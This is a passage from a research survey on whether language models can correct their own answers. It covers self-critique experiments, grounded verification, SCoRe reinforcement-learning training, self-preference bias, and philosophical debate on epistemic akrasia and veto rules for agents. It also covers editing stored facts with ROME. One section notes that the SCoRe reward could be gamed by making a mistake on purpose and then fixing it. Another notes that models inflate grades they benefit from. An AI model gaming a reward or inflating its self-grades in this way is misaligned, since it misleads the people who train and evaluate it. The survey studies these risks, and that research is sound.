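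The survey allowed for exceptions where checking is unusually easy. If a model lists politicians born in New York, for example, it can check each name separately. Another exception is the puzzle of making 24 from four given numbers, because simple arithmetic is enough to check a proposed solution.

### Newer models and easily checked answers

More recent models do better, at least on suitable tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models without tools or outside feedback. One test was to satisfy a list of logical conditions, the task on which other models readily adopted faulty suggestions. These models removed about two-thirds of their errors on average by reviewing their own answers.

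The table shows some of the results. The values of f and b follow from the shares of answers that Stav and colleagues report for each kind of change. BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

| Model and test | First accuracy | Wrong answers fixed (f) | Right answers spoiled (b) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical conditions | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Mistral Large, logical conditions | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | 65.0% |
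| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH open questions | 35.3% | 22% | 7% | 47.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku hardly ever fixed its errors and changed more than three-quarters of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose slightly, though not statistically significantly, because it had so few right answers to lose. This looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes. On the logical conditions, which it could check one by one, the same model didn't change any right answers to wrong ones.

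Within BBEH, models tended to gain more from self-critique on tasks whose answers were easier to verify, as rated by two other language models. Haiku did worse after self-critique in the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. It replaced its clue in about 99% of turns. There was no single correct clue to check against, and Haiku seems to have taken being asked to reconsider as an instruction to change its clue.

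*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and language models reconsider their answers without new information. Non-expert workers and five models answered the same questions twice. On multiple-choice math questions, the people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while the models' changes ranged from a loss of 1.4 percentage points to a gain of 0.5. When guessing the rating that went with a movie review, people's errors shrank and every model's errors grew, though the people had started out less accurate. The people revised less often than the models, but a larger share of their changes were improvements.

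These results count against Kornblith's view that people who reflect usually become more confident without becoming more accurate. The tasks were simple, but so were many of the choices in the experiments he relies on.

Tao and colleagues' explanation of the models' failure is less convincing. They say a model cannot reduce its uncertainty by rereading its own answer unless it gets external information. But the people got no external information either. The answer to a math problem follows from the question, so further thought can find it, and the models that checked logical conditions found many answers this way. The explanation is more convincing for movie ratings, where there is little more to work out. Most of the five models were also old by 2026 standards, although two models from the GPT-5 series showed a similar pattern.

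### Checks from outside the model

When a model lacks a fact, its self-critique needs outside information. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) asked models for facts about chemicals and materials, such as molecular formulas. Software checked their answers against databases and, when it found a mismatch, gave the model the correct value and asked it to answer again. The error rate for formulas fell from 22% to 4%.

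This kind of correction has two parts, detecting an error and repairing it. The share of wrong answers fixed is therefore

f = share of wrong answers flagged × share of flagged errors repaired

For formulas, the software flagged 82% of the wrong answers and the models corrected 97% of those, so f, the share of wrong answers corrected, was about 80%. The share of right answers made wrong, b, is the fraction flagged by mistake multiplied by the fraction of those that the model then changes to wrong answers.

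Detection varied much more than repair. For formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, the software flagged only 19% of the errors, and the error rate fell from 31% to 24%. Polat and colleagues then added a second check, which flagged an answer if the model gave different values when asked several times. Detection rose to about 94%, but accuracy did not improve. The check also flagged most of the right answers and could not supply the correct value.

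Self-critique without tools made answers about formation energy worse overall here: it corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 right ones wrong. The benefit of outside help depended on how accurate a model already was. Qwen3-235B's error rate on formulas fell from 46% to 1%, while GPT-5.5 started at 1% and had almost no room to improve.

External checks can also be wrong. The software flagged 116 answers about the band gap, a property of materials, and 107 of them were correct. The models had given measured values, while the database held calculated ones, which tend to be lower. A model that always deferred to the database would have abandoned those 107 correct answers.

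Running a program or submitting a proof to a proof checker gives a model information it could not have had before writing the program or proof. A search engine could often have helped with the first answer, so Kamoi and colleagues warn that a study which allows search only during the critique may show the benefit of search rather than of critique. A second model helps if it has information the first lacks, or makes different mistakes. Copies of the same model help one another less, which may be why debate did worse than voting.

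### Training a model to correct itself

Developers can also train models to critique themselves better. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first tried training Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of successful corrections. The model mostly learned to leave its answers alone, and it did poorly on its own new mistakes, which differed from those in the examples.

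They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Rewarding correct second answers did not solve the problem, because a model can earn just as much reward by giving its best answer first and repeating it as by learning to correct itself.

Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, training improves the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would have said, so that the model gets practice at changing its answers. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second answer is

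r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where α is a positive number. Fixing an error earns 1 + α, keeping a right answer earns 1, staying wrong earns nothing, and spoiling a right answer costs α.

On competition math problems, the original model's accuracy fell from 52.6% on its first attempt to 41.4% on its second. After SCoRe training, it rose from 60.0% to 64.4%. The model fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from about 10%, and spoiled 2% of its right ones, down from 30%. The change in accuracy between attempts improved by 15.6 points, 14.4 of which came from spoiling fewer right answers, so the model mainly learned when to leave an answer alone.

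SCoRe also did better than voting alone with the same number of responses. With 32 responses per problem, voting among independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4%, while using half of the responses to correct the other half and then voting raised it by 10.5%.

The bonus rewards correcting mistakes, which is not quite the same as rewarding accurate beliefs. Across both answers, a model that is right twice earns a total of 2, while one that is wrong and then right earns 1 + α. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1, so a model could earn more by making a mistake on purpose and correcting it. The rise in first-answer accuracy suggests that their model did not learn to do this on the math problems.

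Later work trains models to check their own reasoning. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained to judge their own solutions became much more accurate at it and could also judge other models' solutions. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes training a model to mark and correct a faulty step as soon as it detects one, before it finishes the answer.

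### Models that backtrack unprompted

Reasoning models often write "Wait" and reconsider without being asked. Developers did not necessarily give them examples of this. DeepSeek's researchers reported that the behavior appeared during reinforcement learning and described one case as an "aha moment". Later studies tested whether such moments fix mistakes.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer on five sets of math problems. In over 90% of cases, reflection ended with the same answer or another right one. The rate at which it turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text but added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

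A good check should confirm a right answer, so a high rate of confirmation is not a fault in itself. The models seem to lack a check that catches wrong answers. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering corrected only five failed answers, and all five corrections concerned formatting. The model mostly repeated its earlier reasoning.

Reflection had a clearer effect as training material. When Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions with more reflection in them, accuracy rose by about 4 points, almost entirely because the first answers were better. The training apparently did not make the models much better at correcting a finished answer.

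d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro studied changes of strategy in the middle of a model's reasoning, mostly in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. Responses with such a change were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the rest. This comparison exaggerates the harm, because about 83% of the changes occurred in sliding-block puzzles that the model almost never solved with or without one. On math problems alone the figures were 14% and 33%. Even that gap partly reflects difficulty, since a model is likelier to change strategy when it is stuck. Comparing responses to the same problem reduced the gap to about 8 points, which still gives no sign that the changes helped.

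When the researchers told the same model to reconsider, its accuracy on math problems rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. By their counts, it corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and changed about 23% of its right ones to wrong ones, so it gained only because most of its answers had been wrong. A model that was right 80% of the time and changed its answers at the same rates would lose about 14 percentage points.

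Other evidence is more favorable to backtracking. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), when reasoning models checked and explicitly corrected a single step, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. Kang and colleagues would miss most such corrections, because they counted only what came after the first complete answer. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in their activations without writing anything down. These models switched from one settled answer to another on 32% of questions, and were more accurate on those questions than on the rest. In 72% of the switches, they dropped the wrong option that most resembled the question. They seem to have started with a superficial match and then rejected it.

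Together with Boppana's finding that written doubts usually accompany real internal changes, this suggests that models correct themselves mainly while working out an answer and mostly defend it once they have stated it.

### Preference for one's own answers

Models may judge their own work too kindly. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that models rated their own texts above those of other models or people, even when human judges considered the texts equally good. The researchers also trained models to be better or worse at recognizing their own writing. The better a model was at this, the more it favored its own texts.

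A model's preference for its own answers can be hard to distinguish from good judgment. A strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that early studies did not separate bias from real differences in quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) notes that many early studies covered only a few models, or had each model judge a different set of competitors, which makes the cause of any bias hard to identify.

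Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, avoided this problem by keeping the error the same and changing only who seemed to have made it. For example, Tsui put the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The size of the blind spot is

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

A model that reached the right answer in 80% of cases when the error was the user's, but only 28% when the error was its own, would have a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 open models was 64.5%. These models clearly had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they left uncorrected.

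Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training data, in which assistants rarely correct themselves. But models may miss most of the errors they make on their own because they don't know enough to catch them. When Tsui presented models with their own real mistakes as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4% to 11%.

When a model checks an answer by solving the problem again, its earlier steps are still in the context, which can cause something like human confirmation bias. *SVSR* (2026) found that this kind of checking was biased toward confirming the answer. Looking for a contradiction gave more balanced verdicts but was less accurate overall. Tao and colleagues found that both people and models revised others' answers more often than their own, and that the difference was larger for models.

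The comparison with human confirmation bias fails when someone asks a model to criticize its answer. Confirmation bias would lead the model to change too little, but GPT-3.5 abandoned about half of its right answers on the common-sense test. Gemma behaved similarly in Kumaran's experiments, where it was too confident in an answer it could see but overreacted to advice against it. Models seem to defend their beliefs less consistently than people do. Whether they keep or drop an answer depends heavily on whether the context treats it as settled or suspect.

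### Reflection-Bench

Most of these experiments concern one answer at a time. *Reflection-Bench* (2024) tests a broader ability, epistemic agency, which it defines as the ability to "flexibly construct, adapt, and monitor beliefs about dynamic environments". It divides this ability into seven parts and adapts a psychological test for each: prediction, decision-making, perception, memory, counterfactual thinking, belief updating and meta-reflection. The tests are adjustable, so that models could not simply have memorized the answers.

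*Reflection-Bench* tested 16 models with three ways of prompting. The models fell into three tiers, and the best showed what the paper calls rudimentary signs of epistemic agency. Every model struggled with meta-reflection, meaning here the ability to recognize overall patterns across many experiences. The models predate those of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

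The definition is useful for comparing abilities, but it leaves out the motivation that Olson requires. A model could do well on all seven tests by following instructions, without aiming to improve how it forms beliefs. The benchmark also treats epistemic agency as a property of the model without tools or added modules, so it would not count what an agent learns by keeping notes on its mistakes.

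Meta-reflection is still the part closest to what Olson means, since Sophie saw her mistake as an example of her haste. A model that corrects its wrong answers one by one without noticing what they have in common would have no reason to change its disposition.

### Who starts the critique and how far it reaches

In the basic loop, the aim initially comes from the developer or user, as it does with other prompts. When a model backtracks without being prompted, the aim is more plausibly its own. This is possible even if the behavior came from training, but a model that checks easy answers more often than hard ones may be following a habit. Checking where it was most likely to be wrong, and choosing a method that could reveal the error, such as running a test, would be better evidence of an aim.

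A critique's effect lasts no longer than that of other text in the context. Training with SCoRe had a more lasting effect, since the trained model handled its second attempts differently on new problems. This effect is like Campbell's trained palate in that respect, except that Kumar and colleagues chose the training.

Whether self-critique improves a model's accuracy depends on how often its first answers are right and how well it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Self-critique can therefore help on questions the model usually gets wrong and hurt on questions it usually gets right. Someone who governed how she formed beliefs would learn which kind of question she was facing and reconsider accordingly. In Zhang's experiments, a separate classifier decided whether the model should reconsider, and it sometimes chose badly.

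## Whether a system should give up a conclusion it judges unjustified

A developer can give a system a rule that withdraws any conclusion its self-assessment rejects, since there seems to be little point in reviewing a conclusion if the system keeps it after judging it unjustified. Agolli calls this rule a veto and argues that it can make a system worse at telling sound reasoning from defective reasoning, even if its self-assessments are usually right.

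The main example is an AI agent that looks for security flaws in a software library. It reads the source code, traces how one function handles untrusted input, and correctly concludes that an attacker could use the function to run forbidden commands. Before it files its report, an evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The evaluator has found no particular error, and this time the warning is wrong. The agent cannot know this, so it accepts the warning in its self-assessment, but it still believes that the function is vulnerable.

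The agent now has epistemic akrasia, meaning that it believes something while also believing that the belief is unjustified. Its two beliefs rest on different kinds of evidence. The source code is first-order evidence because it bears directly on whether the function is vulnerable, while the warning is higher-order evidence because it bears on whether the agent reasoned well.

Many philosophers think a rational believer is never akratic, meaning that it never holds a conclusion it judges unjustified. This alone does not support the veto, because the agent could end the conflict by giving up either the conclusion or the judgment.

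### Which of the two beliefs should go

David Christensen and Sophie Horowitz think higher-order evidence can require people to give up a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* illustrates this with a pilot named Aisha, who correctly works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning even though it still feels clear. Pilots who do such calculations at this altitude get the right answer only half the time. On one common rule, her confidence should match how reliable she would expect herself to be in these conditions, so it should fall from about 99% to 50%.

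The main argument for this view is that keeping the belief would let Aisha reason in a circle. She could argue that her gauges show she has enough fuel, that she concluded exactly that, and that hypoxia therefore can't have affected her. Horowitz adds that if Aisha did this on flight after flight, she could count each conclusion as another success and become sure that she had never been impaired. To rule this out, Christensen and others hold that people must set aside a piece of reasoning when they judge how reliable it was.

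If the gauge readings entail that Aisha has enough fuel, they still entail it after she notices her altitude. Setting that conclusion aside therefore seems irrational, because it seems one should believe what one's evidence entails. Christensen accepts that she cannot meet this requirement and also take her altitude into account. He thinks lowering her confidence is her best response, though still a flawed one. Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues from such conflicts that a belief can be justified even when its holder has strong evidence that it isn't. Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, replies that Lasonen-Aarnio's main argument does not apply to every theory on which higher-order evidence defeats belief.

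In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum agrees that akrasia is irrational but thinks the agent should give up the mistaken self-assessment. His thesis is that "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality". Suppose the agent's evidence requires it to believe that the function is vulnerable. Every rational combination of beliefs open to it then includes that belief. If it could also rationally judge that the belief is forbidden, at least one rational combination would include both the belief and the judgment, which is akrasia. So if akrasia is never rational, then whenever the evidence really requires a belief, it is irrational to judge that the belief is forbidden.

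It follows that when two equally well-informed people disagree, whoever judged the evidence correctly should keep her view. This helps little in practice, because the person who misjudged the evidence will also think she got it right. That does not refute Titelbaum, who says he is evaluating states of mind, not giving advice, but a developer needs a rule that a system can follow. Claire Field argues against his thesis in *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017), starting from the common idea that a belief on any subject can be both rational and mistaken.

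Lasonen-Aarnio, Brian Weatherson and others hold that an agent may keep both its conclusion and its judgment that the conclusion is unjustified. If a belief is rational when the evidence supports it, then the source code can support the conclusion while the warning supports the judgment. Coates likewise argues in *Rational Epistemic Akrasia* that there can be sufficient evidence for both. Lasonen-Aarnio adds in *Enkrasia or evidentialism?* that the problem arises on many other theories of rational belief, because whatever conditions a theory sets, people will sometimes have good reason to think they have not met them when they have.

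Timothy Williamson's example of an unmarked clock suggests that a mild form of akrasia can be rational even without a misleading warning. Chloe looks at a clock face with no numbers, on which the minute hand points to 20. She can't see its position exactly, so she should be most confident in 20 and less confident in 19 and 21. Suppose that, wherever the hand is, the right confidence is 50% in its actual position and 25% in each neighboring one. Chloe is therefore 50% confident in 20. But if the hand is really at 19 or 21, she should be only 25% confident in 20. The confidence she should expect to be justified is

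0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.375

Chloe should be 50% confident that the hand is at 20 while expecting that her evidence supports only 37.5%. Horowitz and Christensen both accept that akrasia can be rational in cases like this, and *The rationality of epistemic akrasia* (Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio, 2021) presents several families of counterexamples to the claim that akrasia is always irrational. These cases make it hard to defend the veto on that claim alone, though they don't show that the agent may ignore the evaluator.

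### Deferring as a policy

The best argument for the veto does not depend on which of these positions is right. It comes from Lasonen-Aarnio, even though she thinks a belief can remain justified despite a misleading warning. *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat* describes Lobelia, who is working through real forensic cases in a mountain hut and correctly concludes that Penelope committed a crime. A doctor friend tells her that she has hypoxia and has probably reasoned badly. The friend is wrong, since people don't normally get hypoxia at that altitude, but Lobelia doesn't know this. She keeps her belief anyway.

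Lasonen-Aarnio thinks that Lobelia may still know who did it, but that her disposition is faulty, because someone who keeps a belief despite such a warning would generally also keep it when the warning was right. It would be better to ignore only the misleading warnings, but Lasonen-Aarnio argues that people can't do this. Similarly, climbers check their knots every time because they can't tell without checking whether they have made a mistake.

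That leaves two options, which are to keep the belief whatever the warning or to suspend judgment. To compare them, let k be the value of knowledge, t the value of a belief that is merely true, and f the cost of a false belief. Suspending judgment is worth 0. If a believer who ignores such warnings has knowledge in a share m of cases, a merely true belief in a share n and a false belief in a share x, then keeping the belief is worth on average

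mk + nt − xf

Lasonen-Aarnio assumes that knowledge is worth at least as much as true belief, and that the harm of a false belief is greater than the value of knowledge. If at least half of the beliefs are false, the total gain from keeping them is at most half the value of knowledge, while the total loss is at least half the harm of a false belief. Keeping them therefore does worse than suspending judgment. If doctors' warnings of flawed reasoning are right 90% of the time, most of the beliefs will be false, because flawed reasoning rarely happens to reach the truth. A weaker warning, such as a 10% chance of hypoxia, might not make suspending judgment the better policy.

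This argument is good when a system cannot tell accurate warnings from misleading ones. But Agolli points out that a system can do better than deferring without telling them apart perfectly, as long as the benefit of the sound conclusions it keeps outweighs the harm from its mistakes.

Lasonen-Aarnio thinks this is impossible because a person would have to be sensitive to an error she had failed to detect. That assumes that any sensitivity to error is available to the person's own assessment of her reasoning. Language models can apparently be sensitive to errors without that sensitivity being available to their self-assessment, since probes found information about Mistral's errors that its self-assessment did not use, and Gemma's confidence affected whether it gave up an answer. Agolli calls an agent dissociated if an internal signal about the soundness of its reasoning affects which conclusions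 it keeps, but its self-assessment has no access to that signal or to evidence of how well the agent chooses what to keep.

### A thousand warnings

Agolli imagines 1,000 cases in which an agent has reached a conclusion and an evaluator has warned that the agent's reasoning was defective. The warning is right in 900 cases and wrong in 100. The agent earns one point for keeping a conclusion based on sound reasoning, loses one for keeping a conclusion based on defective reasoning, and scores zero for giving up a conclusion.

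An agent with no signal should defer. If it gives up every conclusion it scores 0, and if it keeps every conclusion it scores

100 − 900 = −800

A dissociated agent has another option. Suppose its signal appears in 95% of well-founded cases but in only 5% of ill-founded ones. If the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it keeps 95 well-founded conclusions and 45 ill-founded ones, for a score of

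95 − 45 = 50

About 68% of the conclusions the system keeps are well founded, compared with 10% of all those that received a warning. The system therefore does better by following the signal than by deferring to the warnings, even though the warnings are right nine times out of ten.

The signal does not have to be this good. Let π be the share of warned conclusions that are well founded, and suppose the agent gains v points for each well-founded conclusion it keeps and loses w points for each ill-founded one. If the signal is present in a share s₁ of well-founded cases and a share s₀ of ill-founded ones, following it is worth on average

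πs₁v − (1 − π)s₀w

This is above zero, the score for deferring, only if

s₁ / s₀ > (1 − π)w / (πv)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the signal is present when the reasoning was sound than when it was unsound. In the example, v and w are equal and π is 0.1, so the ratio must exceed 9. The actual ratio is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19.

So far the self-assessment has used only the evaluator's record. Agolli next gives it information of its own, such as the result of an independent but fallible check of the reasoning. The table shows how often each combination occurs.

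| Signal | Independent check | Well founded | Ill founded | Agent without a veto | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favorable | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Unfavorable | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
| Absent | Favorable | 2 | 19 | Gives up | Approves |
| Absent | Unfavorable | 3 | 836 | Gives up | Rejects |

The self-assessment cannot use the signal. It approves the 60 conclusions for which the check is favorable, because 40 of them are well founded, and rejects the other 940, because only 60 of those are. It is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, counting the 40 well-founded ones it approves and the 880 ill-founded ones it rejects.

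A developer might reasonably think that a self-assessment this accurate should have the final say. But a veto changes what the agent does only in the second row, where the agent would keep 101 conclusions that its self-assessment rejects. The self-assessment is wrong about 57 of them. A veto would remove those 57 along with 44 ill-founded conclusions, leaving only the conclusions in the first row and a score of

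38 − 1 = 37

The agent therefore does 13 points worse with the veto. The self-assessment does so badly where the two disagree because the agent disagrees with it only when the signal is present, and the signal is present mostly when the reasoning was sound. Most of the self-assessment's correct verdicts are in the last row, on conclusions that the agent would have given up anyway.

The likelihood-ratio condition is also stricter here. The self-assessment rejects 940 conclusions, of which 60 are well founded and 880 are not, so the signal's ratio must exceed 880/60, or about 14.7, to justify keeping any of them. Using a signal with a ratio of 12 would be better than deferring to every warning, but it would not justify overruling this self-assessment. Agolli's signal meets the condition because its ratio is 19 in this group too.

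Lasonen-Aarnio might still object that an agent which ignores its own judgment has a bad disposition, even if it happens to do well. Agolli replies that her criticism applies to people who ignore such judgments indiscriminately. Of the conclusions it judges unjustified, this agent keeps 95% of the well-founded ones and 5% of the others. Christensen's side, which wants belief to follow higher-order evidence, can accept part of this reply. If the signal counts as part of the agent's evidence, the agent overlooked some of its evidence when it assessed itself, and Christensen's side can say that it should revise that assessment.

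The result depends heavily on the points. If keeping an ill-founded conclusion loses 1.5 points instead of one, following the signal scores 95 − 67.5 = 27.5, while the veto scores 38 − 1.5 = 36.5. The veto scores higher whenever the penalty for an ill-founded conclusion is more than 57/44, or about 1.3, times the reward for a well-founded one. Since Lasonen-Aarnio assumes that a false belief is worse than a true one is good, she could accept all of Agolli's frequencies and still favor the veto. The example shows that a self-assessment should not get a veto just because it is reliable, but it does not show that vetoes are usually harmful.

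### When the belief should go

In another of Agolli's cases, an auditing agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries have the same identifier. But different payments in this ledger can share an identifier, and the agent has no other evidence of a double payment. The agent correctly judges its conclusion unsupported but keeps it, when it clearly should give it up.

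The invoice agent and the vulnerability agent both keep a conclusion that they judge unjustified, so a rule based only on this conflict has to treat them alike. A veto corrects the invoice agent but makes the vulnerability agent give up a sound conclusion. Under the opposite rule, which Agolli calls an echo, the self-assessment approves whatever the agent keeps. This gives the right verdict on the vulnerability but would make the invoice agent approve its own mistake.

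Knowing how often the conflict occurs does not help either. Agolli imagines two groups of 1,000 warned conclusions, each with 100 well-founded ones. In both groups, the agent keeps 140 conclusions and its self-assessment rejects all 1,000, but 95 of the kept conclusions are well founded in the first group and 45 in the second. A veto lowers the first group's score from 50 to 0 and raises the second's from −50 to 0. An echo raises the number of correct self-assessments from 900 to 950 in the first group and lowers it from 900 to 850 in the second. The two groups cannot be told apart from the warnings, the conclusions kept and the self-assessments alone.

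For the same reason, a developer cannot measure a system's improvement by how often its beliefs and self-assessments agree. Training that rewards agreement might teach the system to reason better, but it might also teach it to drop sound conclusions or approve bad ones. Some evidence suggests both dangers are real, since models that review their answers often abandon correct ones, and models that benefit from their own grades tend to inflate them. Agreement can also fall when a system improves. If the invoice agent had at first approved its conclusion, then learned to recognize the flaw but kept the conclusion anyway, it would have become akratic because its self-assessment had improved.

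A self-assessment that always agrees with the agent also adds no information. In the example of 1,000 warnings, the self-assessment rejected 101 of the conclusions the agent kept, of which 44 were ill founded, and approved 39, of which one was ill founded. If training makes it approve them all, it no longer distinguishes these two groups.

### Criticism without a veto

Agolli proposes a principle called Comparative Authority, which holds that when an agent keeps a conclusion it has judged unjustified, that judgment is a reason to examine the conclusion further, but not automatically a reason to withdraw it. Under this principle, a developer should let the agent's self-assessment force withdrawal only if there is evidence that this helps the agent tell sound from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep.

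The example shows what further examination can add. Suppose that the agent also reports the conclusions it keeps, and that a report earns or loses a point in the same way. For 0.2 points, it can first verify that a conclusion is well founded and hold back the report if it isn't. Reporting all 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would earn 57 − 44 = 13 points, while checking them first would earn

57 − 0.2 × 101 = 36.8

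For the 39 conclusions the self-assessment approved, checking would lower the score from 37 to 30.2, because it would catch only one mistake. The agent does best if it keeps all 140 conclusions and, before reporting them, verifies only those its self-assessment rejected. This lets it act on its own criticism without giving up the beliefs it criticized. The same reasoning applies to actions. The vulnerability agent could mark its finding as contested, or wait for a second opinion before acting irreversibly, while still believing that the function is vulnerable.

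Agolli also wants the self-assessment to learn from the signal that guides the agent's conclusions. If it could use that signal, it would approve the disputed conclusions, because more than half of them (57 of 101) are well founded. The akrasia would disappear without the agent giving up any conclusions. Evidence of how often the agent had been right to keep a conclusion after a warning could have the same effect. This differs from Aisha counting her own conclusions as successes, because the record would come from comparing the agent's conclusions with the facts. The self-assessment should also keep its own checks, such as inspecting the disputed step, so that it doesn't merely repeat the agent's conclusions.

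This resembles what Olson's archer needs, who can improve her aim only if she sees where her arrows land. It also affects how a system could govern its own beliefs. Obeying every negative self-assessment is a doxastic disposition, and it may be a bad one. A system that recorded when its self-assessments had been right, and adjusted its trust in them accordingly, would be closer to what Olson has in mind. Agolli's recommendations are mostly for designers, though, and a system could follow them without having chosen them.

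### What experiments would have to show

Agolli stipulated the figures in the example, including the accuracy of the signal, the even balance of gains and losses, and the resources needed for verification. The experiments on real models make a dissociated agent plausible, but do not show that any current model is one. They mostly measured correctness, not soundness, and did not test whether, after a credible warning, a signal of soundness still affects which conclusions a model keeps while remaining unavailable to its self-assessment.

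To look for such a signal, researchers would need investigations whose soundness they already know. Some should reach true conclusions by bad reasoning, and others should reach false conclusions by good reasoning from misleading information. Otherwise researchers could mistake a signal of correctness for one of soundness. The warnings should vary independently in whether they are right, how reliable their source has been and how forcefully they are worded. Researchers could then measure the signal's likelihood ratio among the conclusions that the model's self-assessment rejects and compare it with the threshold for that group.

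Another experiment would test whether the model has two conflicting attitudes. A model may call a function vulnerable in response to one prompt and call its analysis inadequate in response to another, without believing either. In Kawada and Kellis's experiments, Qwen3-32B adopted faulty assignments that it had rejected in separate trials, which does not establish akrasia. Agolli suggests changing the signal while keeping the warning the same, then changing the evaluator's record while keeping the signal the same. In a dissociated agent, changing the signal should affect only which conclusions the agent keeps. When the signal is strong, changing the evaluator's record should affect only the agent's self-assessment.

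The argument about design applies even if the model doesn't have beliefs, because a developer still has to decide what to do when two processes in a system disagree. Agolli therefore also proposes comparing a veto, training for agreement, and a self-assessment that can use the signal but keeps its own checks. Each would need a matched control without an incentive to agree. Agolli predicts that a veto will make the model lose sound conclusions after misleading warnings, while sharing the signal will reduce conflict without making the model worse at choosing what to keep. The effect of training for agreement should depend on whether it changes the conclusions or the self-assessments.

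A final test would check whether training had changed the model's self-assessment or only its report of it. The invoice agent might learn to call its conclusion justified but still answer correctly when asked whether two different payments could share an identifier.

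## Training a model on its own judgments, compared with direct editing

A veto overrules some of a model's conclusions without changing the model. To change how the model reaches its conclusions, someone has to change its weights. Direct editing does this to install a particular belief, while training can change how the model forms beliefs in general. Some training now uses the model's own critiques, notes or grades, so the model may appear to be improving itself. Direct editing is a useful comparison because the model plainly is not improving itself when someone edits it.

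### Overwriting a stored fact

When GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, has to complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of", it predicts "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where the model stores such facts and then changed them. To find a fact, they ran the model three times:

1. The model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record its activations.
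2. They add random noise to the representation of "Space Needle", so that the model tends to lose the answer.
3. They add the noise again but restore the recorded activations at one token and layer, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward part of the middle layers, which processes each token separately, rather than the part that mixes in information from other tokens.

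Meng and colleagues treated this feed-forward part as a lookup table. Its weights, W, turn a list of numbers k that represents the subject into another list v that represents what the model recalls about it. Their editing method, ROME, has three steps:

1. Average the activations for "Space Needle" over several texts to get k.
2. Search for a v that makes the model answer "Paris" while still treating the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.
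3. Change the weights so that k leads to v:

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here C summarizes the lists that occur in ordinary text, which keeps the change from disturbing other facts more than necessary. Λ is scaled so that W_new k = v. On 10,000 test facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% after.

Like Vermaire's belief pill, the edit gives the model no evidence that the Space Needle is in Paris. Because k represents the Space Needle, the edit also changes what the model recalls about the Space Needle but not what it recalls about Paris.

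### What an edit leaves unchanged

A person who learned that the Space Needle had moved to Paris would also change her mind about which country it is in and how to get there. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, tested whether editing one of a model's beliefs also changes related beliefs. They trained a very small model from scratch on sentences about an imaginary world in which some facts make others more likely, such as where someone studied affecting what job they probably have.

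The researchers also built a Bayesian model of the same world to calculate what a rational believer would conclude after each edit. The probability of a job is an average over the places where the person may have studied:

P(job) = Σ P(job | school) × P(school)

Suppose an edit makes it 95% likely that someone went to a school where 60% of students become politicians, and 5% likely that she went to one where 10% do. The probability that she is a politician should then be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 57.5%.

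The edited model gave the new answer to the edited question every time. But when the edit should also have changed a second fact about the same person, the model got that fact right only 1% of the time. After one edit, the model placed Grace Stone Coates at San Salvador University. This should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but it did not. The edits did little damage to facts about other people.

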